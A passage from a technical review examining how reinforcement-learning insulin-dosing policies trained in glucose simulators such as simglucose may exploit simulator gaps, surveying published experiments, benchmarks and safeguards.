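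Other omissions make the controller's task harder. Users set the meal schedule before a run starts, so a virtual patient whose glucose is dropping doesn't drink orange juice to raise it, as a real patient would. A controller trained in the simulator may therefore be more cautious about low glucose than it needs to be with real patients.

### Sensor noise and sensor faults

Kovatchev and colleagues built three sources of error into the simulated sensor. Glucose in the fluid under the skin lags behind glucose in the blood, each calibration introduces a bias, and the readings contain random noise. The noise is autocorrelated, meaning that a reading that is too high tends to be followed by another. They stress that independent noise at every reading would be unrealistic.

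The developers checked the generator by comparing its errors with those of 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients. In the real sensors, 68.5% of errors were within 10 mg/dL and 2.3% exceeded 30 mg/dL, compared with 66.7% and 2.8% in the simulated ones. A statistical test showed no significant difference. The developers expected real sensors to do better than the simulated ones in supervised hospital trials.

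This comparison counts how often errors of each size occur and ignores their order. Twelve scattered readings that are 40 mg/dL too low count the same as a full hour of consecutive readings with that error, but the hour-long error is far more likely to mislead a controller. Real sensors do produce long errors. Sleeping on a sensor can push its readings down, inflammation around a new sensor disturbs them, and the electrode degrades with age. Traditional error models also hold only for about 12 hours, the time between two calibrations, while newer sensors run for days without calibration.

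Researchers sometimes attribute features to simglucose that its documentation does not support. For example, *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* includes sensor drift among the errors that simglucose can simulate. Xie's home page lists a choice of sensor model and a random seed but does not mention drift or faults.

A simulator that doesn't model sensor faults could reward a controller for quickly giving a full-sized bolus at the first steep rise in readings, because lag makes early action valuable and a steep rise in the simulator is very rarely false. A sensor that jumps by 60 mg/dL after a bad calibration would trigger the same bolus in someone who has not eaten.

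### Meal schedules, seeds and the hidden state

Simglucose can draw random meals or follow a user-written schedule. Xie's example schedule has 45 grams of carbohydrate at 7:00, 70 at 12:00, 15 at 16:00, 80 at 18:00 and 10 at 23:00. An agent that trains repeatedly on this day doesn't need meal announcements. If its input includes a few hours of glucose readings, it can recognize breakfast and start giving insulin for lunch before noon. It would appear to control unannounced meals very well, but only as long as lunch came on time.

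Random meal schedules reduce the problem, but how much depends on how widely they vary. *Unannounced Meals in the Artificial Pancreas* describes its 14-day scenarios as challenging. Meal times in them have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, so about 95% of breakfasts fall within 20 minutes of 8:30. *Mathematical Models of Meal Amount and Timing Variability* (Camerlingo, Vettoretti and Sparacino, 2020) addresses the problem by adding models of when and how much people eat to the T1D Patient Decision Simulator, which extends the UVA/Padova model to simulate patients' behavior as well.

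Xie's example code sets the random seed to 1 for both the meals and the sensor noise. This makes a run easy to repeat, but it is risky as a training default because the agent sees the same "random" day every time. Using new seeds fixes that, but the agent can still learn to rely on the meal generator's typical mealtimes.

The programming interface creates another risk, because an update to simglucose added a field, `info['patient_state']`, that gives controllers the patient's complete state. That includes the food still in the stomach and the insulin still under the skin, which no CGM can measure. The field is useful for debugging and for plotting the patient's internal state. Standard reinforcement-learning code keeps it separate from the policy's observations, so an agent won't have access to it unless the programmer passes it on.

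If the programmer gives the controller the simulator's meal field, the task becomes much easier, because the controller can dose for food that has not yet raised glucose. A policy that relies on this field could not run on a real pump, so the mistake should surface before it hurts anyone, but the published simulation scores would still be misleading. Blanking the field and rerunning the test would reveal the mistake.

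The table matches the main gaps in simglucose with the models that fill them. The last column is inference throughout.

| Missing from simglucose | Where it exists | Habit it could reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger insulin action at lower glucose | S2013 | Large meal boluses that undershoot |
| Glucagon response | S2013 | None obvious, since its absence makes lows worse |
| Insulin sensitivity that varies over the day | S2018 | Dosing with no margin for sensitive hours |
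| Overnight glucose rise | S2018 | Night doses that suit only a flat night |
| Exercise | Resalat and colleagues' virtual patients | Leaving much insulin active in the afternoon |
| Illness and stress | None of the three versions | Treating every long rise as a meal |
| Blocked infusion set | None of the three versions | Adding insulin whenever a dose seems to fail |
| Realistic variation in mealtimes | Camerlingo and colleagues' meal models | Dosing ahead of an expected meal |

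### The developers' case for the model

The strongest argument for the UVA/Padova model concerns its internal workings. Models with different internal workings can produce the same glucose curve. If a model's liver releases too much glucose and its muscles take up too much, the two errors cancel and the curve still fits. Visentin suspects that the Cambridge simulator, which Hovorka's group fitted to glucose and insulin readings alone, has such errors.

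The Padova group had better data, from 204 people without diabetes who each ate a meal containing one chemical tracer while researchers infused two others into a vein. The researchers used the tracers to estimate separately how fast glucose arrived from the meal, how much the liver released and how much the tissues used. The developers then fitted each part of the model to its own measurements.

A model with sound parts should offer an agent fewer false rewards than one that only matches the total, because errors that cancel under ordinary doses stop canceling when the agent tries unusual ones. This advantage is limited because the volunteers' own pancreases controlled their insulin, and the developers used published rates for how quickly injected insulin leaves the skin. Those rates determine when every dose takes effect for a controller that works entirely by injecting insulin.

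The developers also have evidence that the simulator gets some behavior right. Kovatchev and colleagues checked that the virtual patients reproduce the range of correction factors (the drop in glucose per unit of insulin) found in real children and adults. They also checked that the simulator reproduces glucose traces from children in a clinical trial and from adults during induced moderate lows. They then ran a PID controller similar to one by Steil and colleagues for three simulated days with three meals a day. It gave too much insulin and caused lows a few hours after meals, as Steil's team had seen in people, though Kovatchev and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might have helped. Later, Visentin replayed the meals and insulin of 24 patients in the simulator and found the match with S2013's adults satisfactory.

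*In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (2026) credits the 2009 system with laying the groundwork for two decades of closed-loop simulators. The PID example supports this, and also shows that a simulator can expose a real flaw when run on a longer schedule than the one the FDA accepted. But in that example the simulator was used to screen a controller. A reinforcement-learning agent training in it would have adjusted its doses until the lows disappeared from the simulation, whether or not the new doses would have prevented them in a patient.

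## Experiments that change the simulated meals, noise and body

A gap in the simulator does harm only if a policy depends on it. Researchers can test for this by changing one feature of the simulation, such as how much mealtimes vary, and checking whether a learned controller's performance drops more than a conventional one's. Fox and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind as a small part of a larger comparison.

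### Thirty virtual patients and a tuned PID controller

Fox and colleagues trained a policy three times for each of simglucose's 30 virtual patients and ran every trained policy through 100 ten-day tests, for a total of 90,000 simulated days per method. For comparison, they tuned a PID controller to each patient by searching for the settings with the lowest Magni risk, so the conventional controller was also fitted to the simulator.

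They also tested controllers that give a standard bolus at each announced meal, and a policy that takes all 13 numbers describing the simulated body as input. The table gives medians, except in the last column, which gives the share of runs in which glucose fell below 5 mg/dL.

| Controller | Meals announced | Magni risk | Time in range | Time below range | Catastrophic failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
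| PID | No | 8.86 | 71.7% | 2.0% | 0.12% |
| Learned policy | No | 6.50 | 72.7% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| Basal-bolus rule | Yes | 8.34 | 71.1% | 2.6% | 0.26% |
| PID plus meal boluses | Yes | 8.31 | 76.5% | 3.2% | 0.00% |
| Learned policy plus meal boluses | Yes | 4.24 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| Learned policy with the full state | No | 3.58 | 78.8% | 0.0% | 0.01% |

The paper's abstract leads with a cut in risk of nearly 50%, from 8.34 with the basal-bolus rule to 4.24 with the learned policy plus meal boluses. Without meal announcements, the learned policy's risk was 27% below PID's, but time in range hardly differed. Simulated patients spent about 10 minutes a day below range under the learned policy, compared with 28 under PID, and slightly more time above range (26.2% against 24.7%), a trade that the Magni risk encourages.

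In the table, meal boluses lower the learned policy's risk by 2.26 points, and full knowledge of the body lowers it by 2.92. Most of the avoidable risk therefore seems to come from not knowing about meals, so an agent that can guess them will score better.

### One adult with very regular meals

The standard meal schedule in these experiments is fairly irregular. Each of the three main meals has a 95% chance of occurring on a given day, and each of three snacks has a 30% chance. Lunch falls around noon with a standard deviation of one hour, but never before 10:00 or after 14:00. Meal sizes vary by about 15%.

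Fox and colleagues made meals more predictable for one virtual patient, Adult 1. They removed snacks, made every main meal certain to occur, and fixed its size. They then tested three standard deviations for mealtimes: 10 hours, 1 hour and 0.1 hours (six minutes). The learned policy's median risk was 24% lower at 0.1 hours than at 10 hours, falling from 8.33 to 6.36. PID's was 12% lower, falling from 9.66 to 8.53.

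PID cannot learn when a patient eats, so its improvement must have another cause. Fox and colleagues point out that when mealtimes vary less, two meals rarely come close together, which makes the task easier for any controller. If both controllers benefited equally, anticipation could explain about half of the learned policy's improvement. But a policy that responds to a rise in glucose with a large, early dose might benefit more than PID from well-separated meals, even without predicting them. Choosing each gap between meals at random, from four to eight hours, would help settle this because the meals would be well separated but still hard to predict.

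The "10 hours" may also be misleading. Fox and colleagues don't include the permitted window for each meal in their list of changes to the schedule. If Adult 1's lunch still had to fall between 10:00 and 14:00, the 10-hour setting would spread it almost evenly over those four hours. The actual standard deviation would then be about 1.15 hours, compared with about 0.9 hours for the 1-hour setting.

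The policy receives only the last four hours of readings and doses, not the time of day. It could still use breakfast to predict lunch, because at 11:30 those four hours include most of the rise after a 7:00 breakfast. Breakfast is harder to predict, because after a quiet night the four hours before 7:00 look much like the four hours before 5:00. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the short history discourages learning long-term patterns.

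Fox and colleagues present the result as an advantage of reinforcement learning, and it is one for someone who eats at fixed times. It would become simulator gaming if the policy did worse than PID in a patient whose meals are irregular. Testing this requires training a policy on regular meals, then comparing it with PID on the same days of irregular meals. They did not report this combination, and nobody seems to have published the full test for a reinforcement-learning policy.

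*MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas* (2020) tested a neural network on a different pattern of meals than it was trained on, with larger and more frequent snacks. The network reportedly still controlled glucose. But it had learned by copying a model-predictive controller, so no reward pushed it to exploit the training meals. Its success is therefore weak evidence about agents trained to maximize a reward.

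### A lunch that never comes

Adult 1 can also illustrate how low glucose might fall if a policy gives insulin for a meal that doesn't come. Fox and colleagues give this patient a correction factor of 35.7, meaning that one unit of insulin lowers glucose by about 36 mg/dL. Suppose a policy gives 2 units before lunch while glucose is at 130 mg/dL, and the patient doesn't eat. The expected drop is 2 × 35.7 = 71.4 mg/dL, which leaves glucose at about 59 mg/dL.

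Two units is not a large dose for this patient, who needs about seven for a 70-gram lunch. The correction factor is a rule of thumb, so the actual glucose low could be milder or more severe, and a real person might eat something in time to prevent it.

Whether training discourages the early dose depends on how often simulated lunches fail to appear. Let b be the risk that the dose saves when lunch arrives, c the risk it adds when lunch doesn't, and p the probability that lunch arrives. Ignoring discounting, the early dose improves the expected score if

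p × b > (1 − p) × c

If lunch is skipped, two hours at 59 mg/dL instead of 130 add about 950 points of Magni risk. If lunch arrives and the early insulin holds glucose at 230 mg/dL instead of 250 for an hour, risk falls by about 55 points. When the probability of lunch, p, is 0.95, as in the standard schedule, early dosing lowers risk by about 5 points per lunch on average. In a patient who skips one lunch in five, it raises risk by about 146. In the regular-meal experiment p is 1, so training would favor any early dose that lowers risk when lunch arrives.

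Apart from the correction factor and the 95%, these figures are invented, and nobody has shown that the policies of Fox and colleagues dose this way. But the example shows the reversal that defines simulator gaming, in which the same habit, scored by the same formula, helps in the simulator and hurts the patient. The only difference between the two cases is how often lunch is skipped.

### Seeds, test length and the choice of network

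As described earlier, changing the random seed between training runs made catastrophic failures much rarer, but the remaining ones are easy to miss. Fox and colleagues also tested a second type of policy, which starts from a network trained on another patient and then adapts to the new one. These policies failed in 20 of 9,000 ten-day runs, or 0.22%. None of these failures occurred in the first five test seeds, which cover 450 runs and more than 12 years of simulated time. At a rate of 0.22%, 450 runs should contain one failure on average. If failures are independent, there is a 37% chance of seeing none, so 12 simulated years without a failure are poor evidence of safety.

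When they shortened the test runs to three days, they saw only five failures. They conclude that longer runs fail more often, which is true per run. But the three-day runs had 5 failures in 27,000 simulated days and the longer runs had 20 in 90,000, so the rates per day are nearly the same. Longer runs seem to have more failures mainly because they contain more days, and there is little sign that the daily risk rises as a run goes on.

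The choice of which version of the network to test mattered far more. Training produced a new version after each of its 300 rounds. When Fox and colleagues tested the last version, almost half of the runs ended in catastrophe. When they picked the version with the lowest risk on ten validation days, nearly a fifth did. The rate dropped to 0.07% only when they also excluded every version that let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL in validation.

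The filter clearly helps against unstable training. But it also selects, from 300 controllers, the one that performs best in the simulator, so it can't remove behavior that works only there and might favor such behavior.

The adapted policies give a small hint of how such habits could develop. Before training on the new patient, the networks they started from never failed catastrophically. After five rounds of training, 0.5% of runs failed catastrophically, and by the end 0.22% did. Fox and colleagues suggest that training on one individual may have taught the policies to dose too aggressively. These failures occurred inside the simulator, so they are not cases of a policy exploiting its flaws, but aggressive dosing would be at least as dangerous in a person whose responses are less predictable.

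### Irregular meals, wrong boluses and a compressed sensor

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) tests a broader set of disturbances. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from recorded doses and their results and cannot try out new ones. A PID controller, with random variation added to its doses, generated about 208 days of records for each of the same 30 virtual patients. The algorithm that did best overall, TD3-BC, is trained to choose doses with a high estimated reward, with a penalty for departing from the recorded doses.

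The policy controlled only basal insulin, while a conventional calculator set the meal boluses. In ordinary conditions, the policy kept glucose in range 65.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% for PID. Emerson and colleagues note that part of this lead may come from an estimate of the carbohydrate still being absorbed, which the policy received and PID did not.

Emerson and colleagues varied mealtimes with standard deviations of 0, 30 and 60 minutes. The policy's time in range was at least 3.7 percentage points higher than PID's at every setting. When meals were regular and snacks were removed, the policy's time in range rose by 6.4 points, or about 90 minutes a day. Its time below range also rose by 0.2 points, which was no more than the margin of error. Emerson and colleagues suggest that this happened because the regular training data contained too little variety, which implies that they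 retrained the policy for each meal pattern. If so, the experiment shows that the method can learn from irregular meals, but not that a policy trained on regular meals can cope with irregular ones.

In another test, they overestimated the carbohydrate in every meal by an average of 20% or 40%. A 40% overestimate raises a seven-unit bolus to nearly ten units. PID's time below range increased, but the learned policy's did not increase significantly. At 40%, the learned policy's time below range was 0.6 percentage points lower than PID's, presumably because the policy compensated by cutting basal insulin.

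Surprisingly, time in range improved for both controllers as the overdoses grew. Emerson and colleagues explain that the extra insulin flattens the peaks after meals but makes lows more likely. Simglucose may misrepresent this trade-off because its body model makes lows too shallow. The improvement is consistent with a simulator that understates the harm from large boluses, but it could also have a simpler cause. The calculator corrected high glucose only down to 144 mg/dL, so it may have been giving too little insulin to begin with. Repeating the test in S2013, which has stronger insulin action at low glucose, would help to separate these explanations.

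The sensor test imitated the false lows that occur when someone lies on a sensor. Once or twice a day, readings dropped by up to 30 mg/dL for up to half an hour. The policy's time in range stayed at least 5.9 points above PID's. However, falsely low readings make a controller give less insulin, so they are less dangerous than falsely high readings, which could cause an overdose and were not tested. The simulated errors also came at random hours, whereas real ones are common at night.

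Missing readings harmed performance more. Gaps of up to 30 minutes, once or twice a day, reduced the policy's time in range by as much as 7.3 points, though it still did better than PID. Emerson and colleagues had filled each gap with the target glucose value, so filled gaps and real readings at target were identical in the policy's input. A designer could fix this by marking the gaps.

In the main comparison, none of the 270 TD3-BC runs ended with glucose below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL, although a true failure rate of about 1% could also produce that result. Emerson and colleagues also trained a version of the algorithm that Fox and colleagues had used, and it failed in 13.3% of runs. They tested its final network instead of the best one, arguing that a controller that keeps learning in a patient can't be selected afterwards by its validation score.

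### Training on varied days

An obvious way to make it harder for a policy to exploit regularities in the simulator is to vary the conditions during training. *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an unusually thorough attempt. Mealtimes had a standard deviation of 60 minutes, and the announced carbohydrate ranged from 30% too low to 10% too high. Meal absorption speed varied by 30%. Insulin sensitivity varied by 30% in adults and 20% in adolescents, which should penalize policies that dose without a safety margin.

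The ranges came from physiological knowledge and from checking that virtual patients on standard therapy had glucose control similar to that of real patients. This check calibrates how hard the simulation is overall, but it can't establish that each source of variation has the right size, because too much variation in meals can make up for too little in insulin sensitivity.

Researchers also reuse meal generators from earlier papers. In *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control for Networked Artificial Pancreas* (2026), breakfast has a 95% chance of occurring and falls around 7:00, with a standard deviation of one hour and limits at 5:00 and 9:00. Fox and colleagues used the same figures six years earlier. Breakfast times on this schedule vary from day to day, but an agent trained on it never encounters one after 9:00, such as a 10:00 breakfast on a Saturday.

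### Exercise and a changing body

Few tests of learned policies include exercise. *Data-Driven Robust Reinforcement Learning Control of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2023) reports one, using a controller that was not told about meals or exercise. After training, the controller ran in 2,000 simulated trials of 60 days each. Meals and exercise sessions could start up to an hour early or late, carbohydrate could be 50% above or below the plan, and exercise intensity varied randomly. Average time in range was between 86% and 89% in each patient group, with no severe lows.

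These conditions varied more than those in training, so this is the closest match to the missing meal test among policies trained by reinforcement learning. But the agent had already trained with exercise, so the test could not expose a habit that depends on there being no exercise. The only other controller was also learned, and it reached 76% to 79%. Without PID or a basal-bolus rule for comparison, it is unclear whether the learned policies would have done worse than a conventional controller.

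*Data-Driven Robust Control for Type 1 Diabetes Under Meal and Exercise Uncertainties* (2017) tested two controllers that don't use reinforcement learning in 50 simulated sessions of random exercise, and both correctly cut insulin below the basal rate as glucose fell. Deng, Arao and colleagues (2026) applied offline reinforcement learning to the problem in *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, motivated by the unexpected lows that insulin can cause in physically active patients. No test has yet trained a policy on virtual patients who never exercise and then made them exercise, which is the change a policy trained in simglucose would encounter with its first active user.

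Serafini, Rosales and Garelli tested changes in insulin sensitivity more directly in *Long-Term Adaptation of Closed-Loop Glucose Regulation Via Reinforcement Learning Tools*. A conventional controller set the insulin doses, and they trained an agent to adjust one of its settings, the limit on how much insulin may be active in the body at once. The agent changed the limit after each simulated step, which represented a week of treatment. Insulin sensitivity varied by 10% in training and by 20% in testing. They compared the agent with a manual rule that lowered the limit by 5% after too much time with low glucose and raised it by 5% after too much time with high glucose.

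Eight of the ten virtual adults had no lows with the learned policy, whereas all ten had some with the manual rule. However, Adult 3's time above 180 mg/dL rose from 4.6% to 18.9%, and it reached 77% in the worst simulated week. Serafini and colleagues attribute the extra highs to their reward, which penalizes lows twice as heavily as highs. Because the extra highs are visible in the simulated results, they are a problem of reward design rather than simulator gaming.

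Adult 7 spent 9.3% of the time below 70 mg/dL with the learned policy and only 1.5% with the manual rule. The learned policy may have done worse because it relied on a stable body, and the simulated body changed more in this test than in training. But one policy served all ten adults, and it may have suited Adult 7 badly from the start. Serafini and colleagues did not report how Adult 7 did with the smaller changes used in training, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

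Estremera, Cabrera and colleagues (2022) argue in *A simulator with realistic and challenging scenarios for virtual T1D patients* that available simulators are not challenging enough. For harder tests, they built 47 virtual patients on the Hovorka model, with insulin sensitivity that varies over the day and a library of mixed meals taken from real data. In their published simulations, they checked the virtual patients under preset insulin treatment, without a controller that responds to glucose.

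### What DiabAgent adds

*DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a much wider range of disruptions. Its benchmark has 212 three-day tasks based on 32 designs, which include exercise, illness, changing insulin needs, leaking infusion sets and drifting sensors. In one design, someone takes insulin for breakfast, then cancels the meal and fasts. Instead of UVA/Padova, the benchmark uses a model of the body that includes the effects of physical activity.

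Li and colleagues tested five language models operating a simulated insulin pump, two versions of a basal-bolus rule, and OpenAPS, an open-source closed-loop controller. Half of the score depends on time spent with glucose between 72 and 144 mg/dL, 35% on avoiding lows, and the rest on keeping glucose steady. The best language model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 73.5 out of 100, OpenAPS 71.2 and the plain basal-bolus rule 61.2. None of these controllers was trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator, which Li and colleagues propose as future work, so the scores are not direct evidence about whether controllers trained that way exploit its flaws.

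Two of their case studies still show how easily someone could misread such a test. In one, an adolescent's infusion set leaks repeatedly. The language model changed the set once, after 13 hours. When the leak came back, it kept ordering insulin and reached 60 boluses in three days. It scored 47, against 66 for OpenAPS. Adding insulin whenever a dose seems to fail is one of the habits that simglucose could reward, but this controller did not learn its dosing in a glucose simulator. The same behavior in a learned policy would therefore not be enough to prove that it came from simulator training.

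In the other case, a nine-year-old receives a meal bolus but misses breakfast, then exercises while her sensor reads too high. Her glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 11% of the three days under OpenAPS, a conventional controller, and for 3.5% under the language model. Conventional controllers can evidently do badly on this task too, so a test of a learned policy would need to include one for comparison.

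The benchmark's schedule fixes that meal bolus in advance, so the task measures how well a controller recovers from an early dose, not whether it would give one itself. A policy that anticipates meals might add its own insulin to that bolus. Li and colleagues have released their code, so researchers could try policies trained in simglucose on these tasks. They would need to run each policy both with the meal eaten and with it cancelled, because a poor score alone could reflect the different body model.

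### Checking doses as they are given

Kwon and colleagues trained each policy on a single virtual patient and tested it on nine others. Time in range fell by 8 to 13 points for seven of eight algorithms. They also tested the filter for unsafe doses mentioned earlier, which is called a shield. The shield forecasts the patient's glucose for each of the policy's top-ranked doses and makes the policy less likely to choose any dose whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL. If glucose is already below 60, it blocks insulin and calls for carbohydrate. In type 1 diabetes, shielding raised time in range by 3 to 8 points for six of the algorithms and made almost no difference for the other two. Kwon and colleagues also prove that if the chance of the forecast running more than 10 mg/dL too high is at most α, a dose that passes the check will keep glucose at or above 70 mg/dL over the forecast period with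 probability at least 1 − α. That condition is hard to meet in a real patient. The forecasting model learned from data generated by the same simulator, so it may repeat the simulator's errors, and they warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make its forecasts wrong.

A different safeguard is to fall back on a conventional controller when the policy seems unsure. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning*, create several overlapping versions of a policy and treat disagreement among them as a sign of an unfamiliar situation. They then combine the learned dose with one from model-predictive control (MPC):

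dose = (learned dose × V_mpc + MPC dose × V_learned) / (V_mpc + V_learned)

Each V is a variance, and V_learned grows as the versions disagree more. Suppose the learned dose is 3 units and the MPC dose is 1. With equal variances the patient gets 2 units, but if V_learned is nine times V_mpc, the dose falls to 1.2. Lv and colleagues report that, in simulation, the combined controller gave more time in range and fewer lows than either type of controller alone.

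This should help in situations that training didn't cover. It offers little protection against an error in the simulated body, because every version of the policy learned from that body. If the simulator's lows are too shallow, all the versions may output a similar bolus that is too large, and the formula will count that similarity as confidence.

### Gaps that nobody varied

These experiments reveal only flaws in the parts of the simulation that someone thought to vary. Mealtimes, carbohydrate errors, sensor dips and insulin sensitivity are easy to change because each is a number or schedule the experimenter can edit. Simglucose omits the increase in insulin action at low glucose, but adding it would require changing an equation. A policy that relied on this omission could pass every meal and sensor test in simglucose, because all of those tests run the same equation.

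Training with variation in one factor can sometimes protect against events the simulator leaves out. An agent that trains with 30% swings in insulin sensitivity has to leave a safety margin, which should also help when the patient goes running. This works only if the unmodeled event calls for the same response as the simulated one. A blocked infusion set looks like low insulin sensitivity, which the agent will have learned to treat with more insulin, but a blockage calls for a different response.

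Replacing the whole body model is a broader test because it changes many assumptions at once, including some that nobody has noticed. Emerson and colleagues describe a relevant comparison from Fox's 2020 doctoral thesis, in which policies trained on an imperfect simulator of one adult did better than policies trained offline from recorded data. So an error in the simulator need not ruin a policy, at least for that adult and that error. A second model will also have omissions, and if both models leave out the same thing, such as a week of flu, a policy can do well in both and still be unprepared for it.

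## What learned dosing policies reveal when inspected

Risk scores and time in range summarize a simulated patient's glucose, but two policies with the same scores can dose very differently. Inspecting the doses can reveal a pattern that nobody thought to test for. Researchers at Diabeloop, a French company that makes a commercial closed-loop system, found a suspicious dosing pattern in a policy from their own group.

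### Low basal insulin above 225 mg/dL

Louis, Romero Ugalde and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Insulin Delivery in Type I Diabetes*, trained a policy network with evolution strategies, an algorithm that scores many slightly altered copies of a network and shifts the network toward the copies that scored best. They report that the policy learned the basics of insulin therapy without prior knowledge.

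A year later, Beolet, Adenis and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control*, pointed to a graph in that paper where the policy kept the basal rate low even though glucose stayed above 225 mg/dL for the whole period after a meal. They suggest that the simulator may have caused this, because its glucose never plateaus after a meal and always returns to a steady level. They warn that the policy could leave real patients with lasting high glucose after meals.

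The proposed explanation is that the agent learns to wait because a simulated patient's high glucose falls without extra insulin. On the right basal rate, glucose is steady without food, rises after a meal, and returns to its resting level once the food is absorbed. Extra insulin only speeds up this fall, and it causes a low if it is still working when glucose reaches the resting level. The agent never trains on a patient whose glucose stays high until someone gives more insulin.

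Fox and colleagues' Adult 1, whose glucose drops about 36 mg/dL per unit of insulin, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose glucose is 240 mg/dL and the policy could give one extra unit, which acts evenly over four hours. The Magni score stands in for the policy's training reward.

| Without the extra unit, glucose would | With the extra unit, it would | Average risk without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Fall steadily to 110 | Fall to 74 | 4.7 → 5.9 |
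| Stay at 240 | Fall to 204 | 15.3 → 11.3 |

The extra unit of insulin clearly helps a patient whose glucose has plateaued, but it is a mistake if glucose would fall without it. In real patients, glucose can plateau because a fatty meal digests slowly, because the patient underestimated the carbohydrates, or because an infection has weakened insulin's effect.

Beolet and colleagues identify the simulator as one based on the Hovorka model, so the case is not direct evidence about UVA/Padova or simglucose. But with steady insulin, the S2008 equations for the liver and tissues similarly return a virtual patient to the resting glucose level after a meal. *In-Silico Evaluation of Glucose Regulation Using Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* also describes a simulator in which fasting patients on basal insulin have a constant glucose level between 110 and 180 mg/dL. The incentive to wait could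 therefore exist in several simulators.

### Other explanations for the low basal rate

The only evidence for this explanation is one graph, and nobody seems to have retrained the policy in a simulator that includes plateaus. Three of the four people who wrote the 2023 paper, including Louis, also worked on the 2022 one. They presumably knew the simulator well, which gives their diagnosis some weight, but it is not independent. Their paper also argues for training on patient data instead of simulators, so the example helps their case.

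Insulin left over from a meal bolus could also explain the low basal rate. If three units have yet to act in Adult 1, they should lower glucose by about 107 mg/dL, from 240 to 133, once the food is absorbed. A low basal rate would then be sensible for a real patient too. This explanation gets weaker the longer glucose stays high, because less of the bolus remains.

The graph also doesn't fit the simulator explanation perfectly. If glucose stayed above 225 mg/dL throughout the period after the meal, it was not falling quickly even in the simulator, and the policy was losing reward while it waited. Waiting would still be the best choice if more insulin would have caused low glucose later.

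The reward function may also be why some policies undertreat high glucose after meals. Beolet and colleagues tried a binary reward that gives 1 when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL and 0 otherwise. It sometimes left their agents unable to bring glucose down after meals. Under this reward, lowering glucose from 300 to 200 mg/dL adds no reward because both values are above 180. These agents had learned from patient records, so the problem can occur in a policy that never trained in a simulator.

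In contrast, Beolet and colleagues' best agent added more basal insulin after the meal bolus than the commercial controller whose records it learned from. This is consistent with simulator training having caused the 2022 policy's caution. But they also changed the learning algorithm and chose a cautious bolus calculator to leave room for the agent to add insulin. The comparison can't isolate the simulator's effect because it was with the commercial controller, not the 2022 policy.

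Simulator gaming is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the low basal rate. Researchers could test this by training two policies with the same algorithm and reward, one in the original simulator and one in a version where some meals end in a plateau. If only the policy from the original simulator held insulin back during a plateau, and it did worse there than a conventional controller, the case for simulator gaming would be much stronger.

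### The hour after a meal

Fox and colleagues checked whether their policy responded quickly to food. The policy received no meal announcements, yet it gave 54.7% of its daily insulin in the hour after meals. The basal-bolus rule gave 48.5% and PID with meal boluses gave 47.3%, although both were told about every meal. The learned policy's insulin peaked about 30 minutes after a meal, compared with about 60 minutes for PID without announcements. Fox and colleagues conclude that the policy readily detects meals.

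The timing supports them, but the 54.7% is harder to interpret because it is a share of total insulin. A policy can raise that share by giving less insulin between meals. The basal-bolus rule delivers basal insulin around the clock, whereas half of the learned policy's output range means "no insulin", a design Fox and colleagues chose to encourage sparse dosing. If the basal-bolus rule cut its daily insulin by about 11%, all of it outside the hour after meals, its share would rise from 48.5% to 54.7% without any extra insulin after food. The learned policy's results also fit this explanation, since its patients spent less time below range and slightly more time above it than under the basal-bolus rule. Reporting the units given in each hour would show whether the learned policy gives more insulin after meals or only less at other times.

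The share also can't show whether the policy doses ahead of expected meals, because it excludes insulin given before a meal. The peak at 30 minutes suggests that the policy mostly reacts to rising glucose.

In this simulator, little besides meals raises glucose quickly, so reacting to a rise is nearly the same as detecting a meal. For a patient expected to eat 180 grams of carbohydrate a day, the meal generator produces snacks averaging about 8 grams and main meals averaging 54 to 76 grams, with almost nothing in between. A steep rise therefore almost always means a full meal, and the policy can safely give a large dose early.

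A real patient could break this pattern by treating low glucose. Someone at 60 mg/dL who drinks juice with 20 grams of sugar will see glucose rise fast. Fox and colleagues' virtual patients never treat lows, so the policy has never encountered this kind of rise. If it responded with a meal-sized dose, the patient's glucose would drop too low again. This would count as exploiting the simulator only if PID handled the rebound better. The policy does detect meals well in the simulator, but the published figures can't show how much of that skill would carry over to people.

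### A virtual adolescent who got no insulin

When Fox and colleagues examined patients individually, they found that policies trained from scratch on the virtual patient adolescent#002 reliably gave no insulin. The patient's glucose was above 180 mg/dL 97% of the time, compared with 39.2% under a policy adapted from another patient.

This adolescent is the only one of the 30 virtual patients whose glucose stays below 1,000 mg/dL for ten days without insulin. Giving no insulin therefore avoids the penalty of 100,000 for leaving the permitted range. That penalty is so much larger than the ordinary rewards that the network quickly learned to give no insulin and stopped exploring.

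This is probably not gaming, although it looks like it. Constant high glucose also scores badly on the coded reward, so the agent seems to have got stuck on a poor policy instead of finding a loophole that raised its score. The simulator still contributed by letting the run continue for ten days without insulin, when a real adolescent with type 1 diabetes could die well before then. The median scores across all 30 patients did not reveal the problem.

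### Probes that could separate skill from reliance

Fox and colleagues' policy takes only the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses as input, so a researcher can make up a history, feed it to the network and see what dose it chooses. They published their code, so this kind of test takes little work.

One way to test a policy is to give it a false rise in glucose, such as a sensor reading that climbs 60 mg/dL in half an hour without food and then stays there. No policy with these inputs could distinguish this from a real rise at the start, so the useful measurements are how much insulin the policy delivers before the readings level off and how soon it stops. Seven units, about right for a 70-gram meal, could lower Adult 1's glucose by 250 mg/dL without the meal. A policy that started with one unit and waited for the next readings would do far less harm.

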